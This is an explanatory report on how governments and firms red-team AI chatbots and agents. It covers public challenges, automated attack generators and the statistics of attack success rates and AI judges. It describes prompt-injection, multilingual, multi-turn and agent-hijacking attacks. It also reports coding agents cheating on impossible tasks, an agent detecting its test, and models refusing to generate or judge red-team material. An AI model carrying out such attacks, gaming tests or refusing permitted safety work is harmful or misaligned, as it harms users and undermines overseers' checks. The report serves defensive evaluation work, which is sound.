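The participants also judged whether NIST's risk framework for generative AI helped them find failures. Some of its categories were reportedly too vague to use. One risk they tested for was an unhealthy emotional bond between a user and an AI tool. If an avatar tells a lonely user that it missed them, testers may disagree about whether that is a failure or just politeness. Red-teamers need to know what counts as a failure before they start, and a framework meant for every industry rarely goes into that much detail.

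### The missing report

The participants' findings went into a report that never appeared. The same blogger noted in *unofficial publication* (2025) that it had been due around January 2025 and invited readers to draw their own conclusions. According to The Decoder, several people familiar with the matter said officials withheld it to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. One participant suspected that hostility to work on diversity was a factor. A former NIST employee said such studies were already very difficult to publish under President Biden, which suggests that the change of government was not the only cause. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

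In its July 2025 AI action plan, the Trump administration called for this kind of exercise. It also told NIST to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework the participants had been testing.

NIST did publish its report on the ARIA pilot, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, in November 2025. It covers seven applications from five organisations. This report was probably easier to release because it deals with spoilers and recipes and gives its example results for "Application A" rather than a named product. Even on these simple tasks, annotators could not decide in 111 of 741 judgements whether an application had broken its rules.

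### Singapore's second challenge

In January 2026, IMDA ran another challenge, which tested applications rather than the models beneath them. IMDA's Erica Liaw explained to GovInsider (*Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*, 2026) that citizens mostly encounter AI through applications. More than 80 red-teamers from 14 countries spent three hours trying to make seven simulated applications, including a vending machine and a coding assistant, reveal a hidden flag.

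As in AISI's cyber tests, success meant finding a flag, so annotators had nothing to judge. The organisers gave each participant different flags so that nobody could share them, and they banned brute force. Participants attempted the same seven applications in English and in a language of their own country. Every participant found at least one flag in each language, but only six found every flag in both.

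IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) sorts the attempts into four groups. The regional figures are averages across the countries.

| What the red-teamer relied on | Success in English | Success in regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| The application understands some languages less well | 48% | 59% |
| The model splits unusual text into unfamiliar pieces | 22% | 53% |
| Local manners and signs of authority | 38% | 26% |
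| Making the request look like a legitimate task | 46% | 47% |

Only one row of the table supports GovInsider's conclusion that the applications were "far more secure" in English. The last row shows hardly any difference, and attacks that relied on manners and authority worked less often in the regional languages. Each country also used only one of two underlying models, and because the tasks were the same in both halves, practice in one language could have helped in the other.

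The best-known example from the challenge is even weaker evidence. Before publishing its full report, *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), IMDA released a note comparing one participant's attempts on the same application in two languages. In English the participant needed more than an hour and 58 techniques, but in Khmer a single simple question worked immediately. According to the full report, the participant made 58 "attempts" rather than using 58 techniques, and asked the same question in both languages, though the note quotes two different ones. The application's instructions also told it not to worry about security. A bank can't learn much from this example about how its own chatbot would behave in Khmer.

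The native speakers' observations are more useful. The Singaporean team got further with colloquial Malay than with formal Malay translated from English. The Vietnamese team solved its easy tasks within half an hour but did much worse when it tried the same approach on applications in other languages, such as Malay. A tester who only translated a set of English attacks would have missed the colloquial Malay and might have expected the Vietnamese approach to work everywhere. IMDA therefore recommends separate red-teaming for each language, with prompts rewritten by native speakers, and further tests that mix languages.

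A real product showed a similar weakness in Singapore's sandbox. The technology arm of the Thai bank Kasikornbank submitted a chatbot that explains insurance and other benefits to staff. Testers wrote to it in Thai, romanized Thai, English and a mixture of these. When they asked in Thai about the stock exchange, it named particular securities in a way a reader could take for investment advice.

In the 2024 challenge, however, the teams from India, Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore found it easier to get harmful answers in English, while the other five had more success in their own languages. IMDA reported that 69% of the accepted entries that year were in regional languages. That figure also depends on how many prompts people wrote in each language and how fluent they were, so it doesn't mean that the models failed more than twice as often outside English.

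### A contest with prize money

In 2025, the UK's AISI sponsored an open contest run by Gray Swan, an AI security company. From 8 March to 6 April, almost 2,000 people attacked 22 AI agents in 44 simulated situations. In one, the attacker tried to get an assistant to open another patient's medical records. As in Singapore, the organisers hid the models' names.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that participants made about 1.8 million adversarial attempts, of which some 62,000 succeeded. Every model failed at least sometimes in every kind of situation. Planting instructions in material the agent would read, such as a log file, worked nearly five times as often as typing them into the chat.

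There were too many attempts to check by hand, so software judged them first and AISI's experts reviewed appeals. Participants had a strong reason to appeal when the software rejected their attack, but none when it wrongly accepted one. The experts' review therefore reliably corrected only wrongful rejections.

AISI had helped to calibrate the automatic judge, and its American counterpart joined as co-judge. Gray Swan (2025) lists $171,800 in prizes, shared by 161 people, and fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and AISI for the top ten. The five leaders tied on 924 different breaks, so speed decided their order. Since 924 is 21 times 44, they had probably broken nearly every combination of model and situation on offer, and the contest could no longer measure how good they were.

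All 22 models are now old, and a follow-up contest tested 13 newer ones. Participants had the harder task of making the agent do something harmful and also hide it from the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 464 participants, about 272,000 attempts and 8,648 successes, with success rates ranging from 0.5% to 8.5% across models. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which harmful action to aim for. Real attackers usually lack this information, so the paper treats the results as an upper limit for attacks of this kind.

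A few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. A model could therefore look safer in a second contest just because three or four of the best attackers did not take part.

The US centre, then called CAISI, helped with the analysis and planned to use the data to improve its own tests. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks developed against the more resistant models often worked on the weaker ones, but not the other way round. A government with only a few expert red-teamers should therefore probably start them on the most resistant model.

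### What ordinary users find

Skilled attackers are good at finding ways past defences, and subject specialists can recognise harmful answers that look fine to other people. Both may miss what happens when someone uses the product without trying to break it. The law firm Mintz (2024) quotes NIST's warning that red-teaming "cannot provide direct insights" into regular use. ARIA therefore included field tests, in which people used the same applications for their intended purpose.

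The example scores in NIST's pilot report rate risk from 0 (lowest) to 10 (highest). One television guide scored 3.55 with red-teamers and 4.29 with ordinary users. Under NIST's rules, an application also failed if it withheld information it was allowed to give. An attacker hunting for spoilers may hardly notice this kind of failure, which will annoy a viewer who only wants to know what a series is about.

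One meal planner did worst on NIST's fixed list of prompts, scoring 6.30 (higher is worse), compared with 3.39 with red-teamers and 2.80 with ordinary users. The list included a nut allergy, coeliac disease and a request for hamburgers that were as raw as possible. These scores come from a small pilot and mix annotators' judgements with users' opinions, so they can't establish which method is best. But they are a reason for officials to keep testing with fixed prompts and ordinary users after hiring red-teamers.

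### A public model for red-teaming

Kennedy and colleagues want governments to hold public exercises regularly. They argue that most people who can red-team at scale work for AI developers, that firms building applications tend to trust the models they build on, and that public bodies have not seen testing as their job. In their proposal, a public body and outside organisers recruit testers widely among a country's residents, and firms submit their products. Small firms would get testing they could not otherwise afford, and the testers would know local customs that a developer's team might not.

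The paper is more convincing about the need than about the results. It relies on the ARIA pilot, the Arlington exercise and Singapore's first challenge. Several of its authors work for Humane Intelligence, which helped run all three, and one works for IMDA. The paper doesn't compare what the public found with what a developer's own team found in the same product, which would be the most direct test of its claim.

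The proposal also relies on a public partner to serve the public interest, but in Arlington the public learned about the findings from journalists. The paper does not name the government body involved. A future organiser could ask for a written agreement on publication before the exercise, with a fixed delay to give companies time to repair the faults.

Volunteers are not representative of the public. People who answer an open call have free time and an interest in AI, and choosing the top scorers for the next round narrows the group to those who are best at breaking models. IMDA accepts that a handful of experts can't represent all the cultures and languages of a country. Kennedy and colleagues reply that the alternative, a developer's in-house team, is often less diverse still. Organisers can show that a fault exists without a representative sample, since one Telugu speaker getting terrorist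 recruitment advice from a model is enough. Estimating how often the public will run into the fault requires a representative sample, and none of these exercises can provide that estimate.

Unpaid work is harder to defend. In the Gray Swan contest, participants made about 900 attempts each on average, and more than nine out of ten received no money. The prizes came to roughly ten cents per attempt, or under three dollars per successful one, and the AI companies that co-sponsored the contest received the full set of attacks. If a company can sell a safer product because of what the public found, the public has a reasonable claim to a share of the proceeds. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) examines the roles that institutions, experts and the public play in organising red-teaming.

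Supporters can answer that people join freely and get something out of it. The blogger in Arlington called the event an "amazing experience" and met engineers and White House staff there. That is a fair defence of a two-day event, but it would be a poor one for a permanent programme that companies came to depend on. Unpaid work also keeps out people who can't give up their evenings without pay. Participants in Singapore suggested inviting students and volunteers because they would have more time, which would make the problem worse unless somebody paid them. Hourly pay would also reduce the temptation to write whatever scores quickest.

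Writing adversarial prompts can also be unpleasant. In Singapore's first challenge, people spent hours getting models to produce insults about groups in their own countries, sometimes presumably including their own group, and annotators then had to read them all. Content moderators, who review abusive posts for social media companies, have long reported psychological harm from similar material. Organisers can reduce exposure by using stand-ins such as spoilers and flags, but then they are testing something other than the real danger. Where they need the real material, they can let people choose their topics, keep sessions short and offer support afterwards.

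Kennedy and colleagues discuss neither pay nor distress. In its questionnaire, NIST asked red-teamers how much effort the attacks took and whether they would use the application again, but not how the work had affected them. Adding that question would take almost no effort and would give the next organiser better evidence than a comparison with content moderators.

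## How software generates adversarial prompts

A lender that wants to test its customer-service chatbot can hire people to write adversarial prompts for a day, or it can have software write them overnight. Most such software follows roughly the same loop:

```
store = a few seed prompts
repeat until the budget runs out:
    take a prompt from the store
    change it (its topic, style or language, for example)
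    send the new prompt to the target
    have the judge score the reply
    keep the new prompt if it is unlike the stored ones,
        or more effective than the one it would replace
```

The lender's seed prompt might be a plain request for another customer's balance. A language model rewrites it, for example as a complaint or in Polish, and the judge checks whether the reply reveals account data. Prompts that almost work are also worth keeping, because the next rewrite can build on them.

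### Half a million questions

In an early version with no store, Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind used one language model to write questions for a chatbot and a trained classifier to judge the replies (*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, 2022). They generated 500,000 questions by asking the model for a list. Only 3.7% drew an offensive reply, but that still gave them 18,444 failures to study.

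The team then trained the question-writer with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for questions that led to offensive replies. Its success rate rose above 40%, but 78% of its questions now contained the word "invisible", because the chatbot answered badly when asked what it would do if it were invisible. The second test had mostly found the same fault thousands of times, but an official comparing only the success rates would think it had found more faults. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) added techniques that push the question-writer to keep trying new kinds of questions during this kind of training.

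Testers can also plan the variety of prompts in advance. *AART* (Radharapu, Robinson and colleagues, 2023) describes a method developed at Google. Developers have a model list the harmful topics that their policy covers, the kinds of text their application can write, and the regions where its users live. They prune the lists and decide how many prompts each topic should get. The software then generates prompts that combine items from the lists, such as insurance fraud, a press release and Chile. It labels each prompt with those items, so developers can check what the set covers without reading all of it.

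In a demonstration, the researchers skipped the pruning to show the raw output. Five places (Mexico, Europe, Africa, Asia and Micronesia) made up 53% of the regional mentions, and cockfighting was one of the five most common harms. Few developers would choose those priorities, so a person should do the pruning. The evaluation also counted keywords in the prompts, which shows what the set covers but not whether the prompts make an application fail.

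### A place for every kind of attack

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) stores its prompts in a grid, called an archive, with ten risks, such as fraud, along one side and ten attack styles, such as role play, along the other. Each of the 100 cells keeps only the most effective prompt so far for its risk and style.

The software takes a stored prompt and chooses a different cell for it, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak. A model rewrites the prompt to fit that cell's risk and style. The software discards the rewrite if it is too similar to the original. Otherwise, the target answers it, and a judge compares the reply with the one that the cell's current prompt produced. The cell then stores the prompt that drew the more unsafe reply.

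The similarity check lowered the share of prompts in the final archive that worked from 99% to 92%, but it made them much more varied. Without it, many were close copies of each other. These percentages cover only the best prompts the search found and don't measure how many attempts failed along the way, so they aren't comparable with the 3.7% of Perez and colleagues.

Samvelyan and colleagues also repaired one of their targets, a small Llama 2 model, by training it on prompts from several archives. The success rate of prompts from other archives, which the model had not seen, fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when they ran a new search against the repaired model, 39% of the prompts in the new archive worked. A regulator who asks a firm to test again after a repair should ask for a new search, because prompts from earlier searches can make the repair look much better than it is.

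*RainbowPlus* (2025) drops the limit of one prompt per cell, which it criticises for restricting variety.

### Measuring how widely a run has searched

Three measures are common enough to appear in a test report, or useful enough that they should:

```
coverage  = filled cells ÷ all cells
diversity = 1 − Self-BLEU
distance  = 2 ÷ (n(n − 1)) × the sum of ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖ over all pairs i < j
```

Samvelyan and colleagues count a cell as filled if it holds any prompt, even an unsuccessful one. A regulator will usually care more about the share of cells with at least one confirmed failure, so the report should state which measure "coverage" refers to.

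Self-BLEU measures how much the prompts' wording overlaps. If they all use the same words, it is 1 and diversity is 0. But it compares only wording, so the same attack in two languages scores as highly diverse. In *Persona Teaming*, Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025) therefore also measure distance in meaning. They convert each of the *n* successful prompts into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtract the numbers for its seed. The result, *v*, describes how the prompt changed. The formula averages the distance between these changes over all pairs, so a high value means that the prompts changed from their seeds in different ways.

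Suppose a regulator wants the lender's chatbot tested for 10 risks, with 8 attack styles, in 4 languages. That makes 10 × 8 × 4 = 320 cells. Two testing firms each send 6,400 prompts:

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful prompts | 1,600 | 400 |
| Attack success rate | 25% | 6.25% |
| Cells with at least one failure | 40 | 250 |
| Coverage | 12.5% | 78% |

Firm B's results are more useful to a regulator deciding whether the chatbot is ready for customers. They show that the chatbot fails across most of the grid, so blocking a few tricks will not be enough. Firm A probably found some reliable attacks and repeated them. That helps engineers fix those faults, but the regulator still knows little about the other 280 cells.

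The regulator also needs to know how many prompts went into each cell, since a cell may be empty because the chatbot resisted the attacks or because the firm never tried any. If Firm B spread its prompts evenly, each cell got 20. An attack that works one time in ten has about a 12% chance of failing 20 times in a row, so some of Firm B's 70 empty cells may be unsafe too. The filled cells also need checking. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 100, Firm B's run contains about 60 false failures, and some of the 250 filled cells might contain only false failures.

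Coverage also depends on how a firm defines its grid. If Firm B left out language, its grid would have 80 cells, and it might report 100% coverage without sending another prompt. Firms should therefore publish the grid with the score. According to *AutoPI* (2026), the pipeline that red-teams Google's Gemini 4 rewards new manipulation techniques, but there is no published list of techniques or coverage figure to check it against. *AutoPI* also cites evidence that generators trained to produce diverse prompts tend to raise the diversity score without making the prompts meaningfully more varied.

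Finally, cells are not equally important, and customers will run into some of these failures far more often than others. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) suggest using red-teaming to find failures and field tests to measure how common they are in regular use.

### Adding personas

A grid of risks and styles leaves out who is asking. Deng and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University and Apple, added personas to RainbowPlus by having a model rewrite each prompt as an imagined person might phrase it. Some personas are expert attackers with a motive and relevant skills, and others are ordinary users described by details such as age, home town, religion, politics and wealth. The researchers wrote four personas by hand for some runs. In other runs, a model kept inventing new ones, and the software switched to a new persona if it suited the prompt at least as well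 as the old one.

The 2025 experiments targeted GPT-4o with 2,000 rewritten prompts per condition. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) extended the experiments to six models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Both sets of experiments took their seed prompts from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests.

| Added to RainbowPlus | Success, GPT-4o | Diversity, GPT-4o | Success, six models | Diversity, six models |
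|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11% | 0.61 | 15% | 0.59 |
| Political strategist (expert) | 18% | 0.49 | 21% | 0.55 |
| Historical revisionist (expert) | 28% | 0.51 | 26% | 0.58 |
| Stay-at-home mother (user) | 13% | 0.60 | 14% | 0.57 |
| Yoga instructor (user) | 13% | 0.54 | 13% | 0.63 |
| Invented experts | 23% | 0.62 | 22% | 0.63 |
| Invented users | 15% | 0.67 | 16% | 0.67 |

Invented experts did best overall, producing clearly more successes than RainbowPlus alone and slightly more varied prompts. The ordinary users appeared less effective. Every persona in the table beat that baseline on GPT-4o, but across the six models the mother and the yoga instructor fell slightly below it.

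Much of the historical revisionist's success may come from moving requests into the past, which RainbowPlus's existing "historical scenario" style also does. GPT-4o also wrote and judged the prompts in both studies, so its own blind spots could have affected the scores. Still, *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting (PCAP)* (2026), from IBM, offers independent support for the general idea. It reports more successes and more varied prompts after adding personas to a different search method.

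Regulators would probably find personas most useful for testing equal treatment. If the lender's chatbot protects account data from a customer who writes formal English but not from one who writes like a worried pensioner, it has a defect that average results would hide. Deng and colleagues recommend reporting which personas failed to cause harm as well as which succeeded, so that the results don't read as a ranking of dangerous identities. They also advise basing a persona on someone's circumstances, such as working nights or caring for a parent, instead of on supposed traits of a group. The 2025 paper suggests studying how policymakers could use the method in sandbox evaluations, but neither version does this.

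The 2026 version includes a study with 11 people who test AI systems professionally. They wrote their own personas, which software used to rewrite prompts. Participants who edited the rewritten prompts more tended to succeed more often, while those who wrote more personas tended to succeed less often. With so few people, this is only weak evidence that improving prompts is a better use of a tester's time than writing more personas. Participants were also more willing to explore harmful topics as an invented character than as themselves. This might make the work less distressing, though prompts written in character may sound less like those of real users.

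### Conversations and agents

Most older generators send one text message and judge one reply. *FERRET* (2026) extends the search for adversarial prompts to whole conversations and to images. Testing whole conversations matters because a model that refuses a harmful request made in one message may still comply when the request is made in stages.

*EvoFlint* (Qiao, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) searches for conversation plans. Each plan has several stages, each with a goal and a limit on the number of messages, and an attacking model improvises the wording. The software alters and recombines the plans, then sorts them by type of risk. It scores plans on how often they work and on the worst reply they draw, so a plan that partly succeeds ranks above one that the target always refuses.

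EvoFlint got 36% of 159 harmful requests past Claude Sonnet 4.6, 60% past GPT-5.4 and 94% past the open-weight model Qwen3-32B. Its average across these three models and the much older GPT-4o was 72%, compared with 44% for the best earlier system. All four models now have stronger successors. The archive will probably remain more useful than the averages, because it shows which types of harm a model's safety training has missed.

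Testing with conversations takes more computing than testing with single messages. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) reduces the computing needed by sending single messages first and starting a conversation only where those messages exposed no failure. The lender could do the same.

Testing an agent requires more than a prompt. For example, to test whether an email can plant a false instruction in an agent's memory, the software has to create the mailbox, an ordinary task for the agent and a way to inspect the memory afterwards. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) generates all of this for assistants such as OpenClaw, the agent that worked out who was testing it at AISI. It combines 9 risks with 12 strategies, giving 108 pairings. Without guidance, a generator keeps returning to a few of these, so the software counts the attacks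 in each pairing and directs the generator to those with few.

The software also rejects invalid tests. It checks that the agent will come across the attack while doing its normal task and that the damage doesn't already exist at the start. If a file is missing before the test begins, for example, its absence afterwards doesn't show that the agent deleted it. Each successful attack cost less than ten cents to generate.

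The benchmark contains 330 of the cases. When OpenClaw ran on GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, attackers managed to plant something harmful in over 60% of the relevant cases. On two older agent benchmarks, attacks on the same models succeeded at most 1% of the time, so an official relying on those would have seen almost nothing wrong. The new rates are partly a result of selection, because the software tries each case on OpenClaw with one particular model and keeps only those where the attack works. The benchmark is therefore useful for comparing agents, but it gives a poor estimate of how often attacks will succeed in real use.

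OpenAI has gone furthest in training the attacker. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that learns to attack other models while they learn to resist. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of attacks, much as the DeepMind generator had with "invisible". Training against a varied group of defenders made it look for each one's particular weaknesses. Automatic checks reject attacks that a real attacker could not carry out, such as altering the target's search tool.

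Wallace and colleagues tried GPT-Red in scenarios from the prompt-injection contest that Dziemian and colleagues reported. GPT-Red found working attacks in far more of them than the human participants had. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and GPT-Red's success rate in these scenarios fell below 4%. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human attacks from the contest.

This is strong evidence that software can beat people at finding attacks once somebody has chosen the scenario, but weaker evidence that GPT-5.6 is secure. GPT-Red had helped to train GPT-5.6, and people could still think of scenarios that GPT-Red's designers had not. Wallace and colleagues make the second point too. Few regulators could train such an attacker, because training GPT-Red took about as much computing power as OpenAI's reinforcement learning for a recent flagship model. But they could ask a developer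 for access to one.

### What generators miss

A generator develops prompts from its starting material, so it may miss problems which that material leaves out. Perez and colleagues warn that a biased model will write fewer questions about some groups and topics. EvoFlint starts from published types of attack, so it doesn't have to rediscover them, but this may steer it away from unknown ones. The organisers' original list of biases for Singapore's first challenge omitted caste, so a generator using that list could have reported full coverage without testing for caste bias.

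People can supply these missing cases, and software can then multiply them. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2026) describes a tool in which a person marks a bad reply and explains what is wrong with it. The software generates similar cases for the person to label and adds them to a permanent test set. The lender could use this to turn one customer complaint into dozens of checks for the next version of its chatbot.

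Generated tests can also be unrealistic. One of the 11 professionals in the persona study thought most of the prompts sounded like an outsider describing a group instead of a member speaking. The problem is worse when software invents a whole situation. Petri, a widely used testing tool, has an "auditor" model make up the scenario, play the users and simulate the results of the target's actions. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) explains that this can produce contrived stories and clues that reveal the situation is a test. Its method instead gives the auditor records of real coding sessions to continue.

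The auditor's instructions can change the result substantially. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) used Petri to measure how badly coding agents cheated on impossible tasks, on a scale from 1 to 10. When the auditor was given real software as inspiration, the average score for one pair of auditor and target fell from 4.8 to 1.3. When it was given records of the target's earlier benchmark runs, another pair's score rose from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of that increase remained when the auditor saw only a summary of the benchmark. The targets were the same throughout, so a regulator comparing two products should require the same generator and settings for both.

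Some models refuse to do this work. In the same study, OpenAI's systems flagged requests to GPT-5.6 as a possible cybersecurity risk, so the researchers had to exclude its tests of harmful compliance from their analysis. Claude Sonnet 5 refused so often as a judge that they replaced it with three open-weight models. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) dropped 32 of Petri's 181 starting instructions, some because they triggered content filters.

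The generator is most likely to refuse on the most dangerous topics, which can leave gaps where a regulator most wants results. Test reports should list the cells that the generator refused to fill separately from those where the target resisted the attack. Government testers may need a helpful-only model to write the attacks, as well as one to test. OpenAI used a helpful-only model as the attacker in some of its experiments.

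## How responses are scored and what an attack success rate means

The lender's software sends the chatbot thousands of adversarial prompts and saves the replies. Testers usually summarise such a run with the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the judge marks the chatbot's reply as a failure. The rate depends on which prompts the testers sent, how many tries they allowed, what they counted as a failure and how often the judge was wrong.

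### One try or a hundred

Suppose a prompt has a 2% chance of making the chatbot reveal another customer's balance. If each try is independent, the chance that 100 tries all fail is 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13%. An attacker who sends the prompt 100 times therefore succeeds at least once about 87% of the time. A tester could accurately report either 2% or 87% for the same prompt and chatbot. The lower figure is more relevant if the lender locks an account after a few suspicious messages, and the higher one if an attacker can keep trying without penalty.

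Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that an "attack success rate" often counts goals instead of attacks. A goal is a harmful request, such as help with a phishing website, and it counts as met if any attempt works. In one of their examples, a research team reported 89% for its own method and 31% for an older one against the same Llama 2 model, but the new method had 392 replies per request to choose from and the older one had only one.

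Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how often plain requests succeed when they are repeated. They sent 160 plain requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that makes its output very random. For 83% of the requests, the judge marked at least one reply as a failure. In an earlier study, the best of 17 attack methods scored 88% on the same model with a similar number of tries, and most of the methods scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable. A testing firm that reports an attack's best result from 50 tries should also report the success rate for 50 tries of the plain request.

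### What 300 clean results prove

If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 random prompts would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. A tester who finds none can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after a test with no failures is 3 divided by the number of prompts, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts without a failure. If the chatbot receives 50,000 such messages a day, a rate just under 1% would still mean nearly 500 failures daily.

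This limit applies only to the kinds of prompts the tester sampled. If the 300 prompts came from ordinary English-speaking customers, they give no limit for customers writing in Polish or for an attacker who searches for the one wording that works. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) focuses on rare failures like these and separates the gaps in the evidence that more data can close from those it can't. For example, another 10,000 ordinary messages would lower the limit for ordinary customers, but the limit still wouldn't apply to attackers.

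### What counts as a failure

The 160 requests in that earlier study were meant to break the usage policies of large AI companies, but some were not harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two that were clearly allowed. The earlier study had reported a success rate of over 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on such uses. Some of those successes were probably answers the models were allowed to give.

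A reply can also comply with a harmful request and still be useless. The US centre CAISI therefore used two measures when it tested a Chinese open-weight model in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Grading models counted the replies that fully complied, and a separate check measured how much relevant detail each reply contained. Publicly known attacks often made GLM-5.2's replies less detailed, so an attack that gets past a refusal may leave the attacker with a worse answer. The centre's biology test measures compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a detailed but wrong answer would still count as a failure of the safeguards.

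The form of the request mattered even more. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks. When the centre gave it ten practical tasks that involved developing working exploits, without the malicious wording, it refused none. An official who saw only the first result would think the model was quite reluctant to help attackers.

### When the judge is wrong

Software does most of the judging in a large run. Suppose the lender's chatbot really fails 1% of the time, and the judge catches 90% of the failures but also wrongly flags 2% of the safe replies. Out of 10,000 replies:

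| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe replies | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The judge classifies about 98% of the replies correctly, but 69% of its flags are wrong, and it gives an attack success rate of 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate. Safe replies are so much more common than unsafe ones that even a small error rate among them produces most of the flags.

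Statisticians have had a correction for this since 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI judges. In the lender's case it gives:

```
true rate = (reported rate − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)
          = (2.88% − 2%) ÷ (90% − 2%)
          = 1%
```

To use the correction, the lender needs people to label a sample of replies so that it can estimate the catch rate and the false-flag rate. The correction works well for common failures and badly for rare ones. If people check 200 safe replies and find that the judge wrongly flagged four, the estimated false-flag rate is 2% and the correction gives the right answer. If they happen to find six, the estimate rises to 3% and the corrected failure rate falls below zero. When failures are this rare, the lender would do better to have people read all 288 flagged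 replies and a sample of the others.

The correction is also unreliable when the judge is poor, because the formula divides by the gap between the catch rate and the false-flag rate, and a small gap magnifies any error in the estimates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that using one labelled sample to correct the scores of several models is also risky, since the judge may make different mistakes on each model.

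A judge that misses most failures can give a bad product a failure rate of 0%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge for AI agents that handle transactions, which recognised only about a fifth of known failure patterns and flagged nothing in one dataset. The paper concludes that a 0% rate from such a judge puts no limit on the true rate unless people have independently checked some of the replies. Even with that check, the limit is much weaker than it would be with a judge that caught every failure. If the lender knew that its judge caught 20% of failures, 300 replies without a flag would show only that the true rate was below about 5%.

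Adversarial tests are particularly hard to judge because attacks can produce garbled or evasive text. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four common judge models with human labels on 6,642 replies. The replies came from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack. In samples with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges did only slightly better than guessing. This overstates how bad they are in general, because the researchers included only replies that another judge had already flagged, which leaves out the plain refusals that are easy to recognise. But testers count flags to calculate the success rate, and by the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of these flagged replies harmful, or 22%. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless the other way round, apparently by mistake.)

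Repeated tries increase the effect of a judge's errors. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of safe replies and its errors are independent, 100 tries against a perfectly safe chatbot will produce at least one "success" about 87% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found the same problem in practice. One attack method that generates up to 10,000 replies per request had the highest success rate against one of the models, but the lowest after correction for false flags. Adding more judges did not solve the problem, because on some kinds of request nearly all of them agreed on the wrong answer.

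### The agent-hijacking tests

In January 2025 the US centre published an experiment on agent hijacking, in which attackers plant instructions in material an agent reads. The experiment shows how much the choice of attacks and the number of tries can affect the results. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes how staff used AgentDojo, a free test framework from ETH Zurich that simulates office work, travel, messaging and banking. In each scenario, the agent has an ordinary task from its user and comes across planted instructions for a harmful one. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the harmful task.

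The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the most resistant models at the time. AgentDojo's strongest built-in attack worked in 11% of scenarios. Red-teamers from the American and British institutes then developed new attacks for this model, using some of the office tasks and holding others back for the final measurement. Their best attack worked 81% of the time on the held-back tasks. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, though the red-teamers had not designed them for those. The model had become better at resisting known attacks, and a test of only those attacks would have missed most of the danger.

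In a second experiment, the centre found an average attack success rate of 57% across five harmful tasks with one try each, rising to 80% after 25 tries. If every attack had had a 57% chance of success on each try, practically all of them would have succeeded within 25. The rate stayed well below 100% because the agent resisted some attacks almost every time. The calculation with 2% and 100 tries therefore works for a single prompt with a known success rate, but not for an average over many prompts.

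An average also gives every attack equal weight, regardless of the harm it would do. One of the five tasks was to send a harmless email to a stranger. Another was to email the user's five largest files to the attacker, delete the originals and demand a ransom. The ransom attack succeeded less often than average but would do far more damage. Getting the agent to download and run a malicious program was both likely to work and dangerous, so a firm should fix that weakness first.

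The centre has since used similar tests to compare models from different countries. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that agents built on the most secure of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were 12 times as likely to follow planted instructions as agents built on leading US models. The same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting around refusals, compared with 8% for the US models. The second comparison is easier to use because it gives both rates. A twelvefold difference could mean 12% against 1% or 96% against 8%, and a firm choosing a model would react to those very differently.

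By July 2026, the known attacks had lost much of their value as a test. The centre tried 31 public hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none ever worked. It then ran software that searches for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these for more rounds than the other open-weight models in the comparison, but for fewer than the closed US models. This second test covered only one harmful task and one way of delivering the attack, so it is limited evidence of how the models rank. It does show that a model with a score of zero against public attacks may still be vulnerable to new ones.

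### When two rates can be compared

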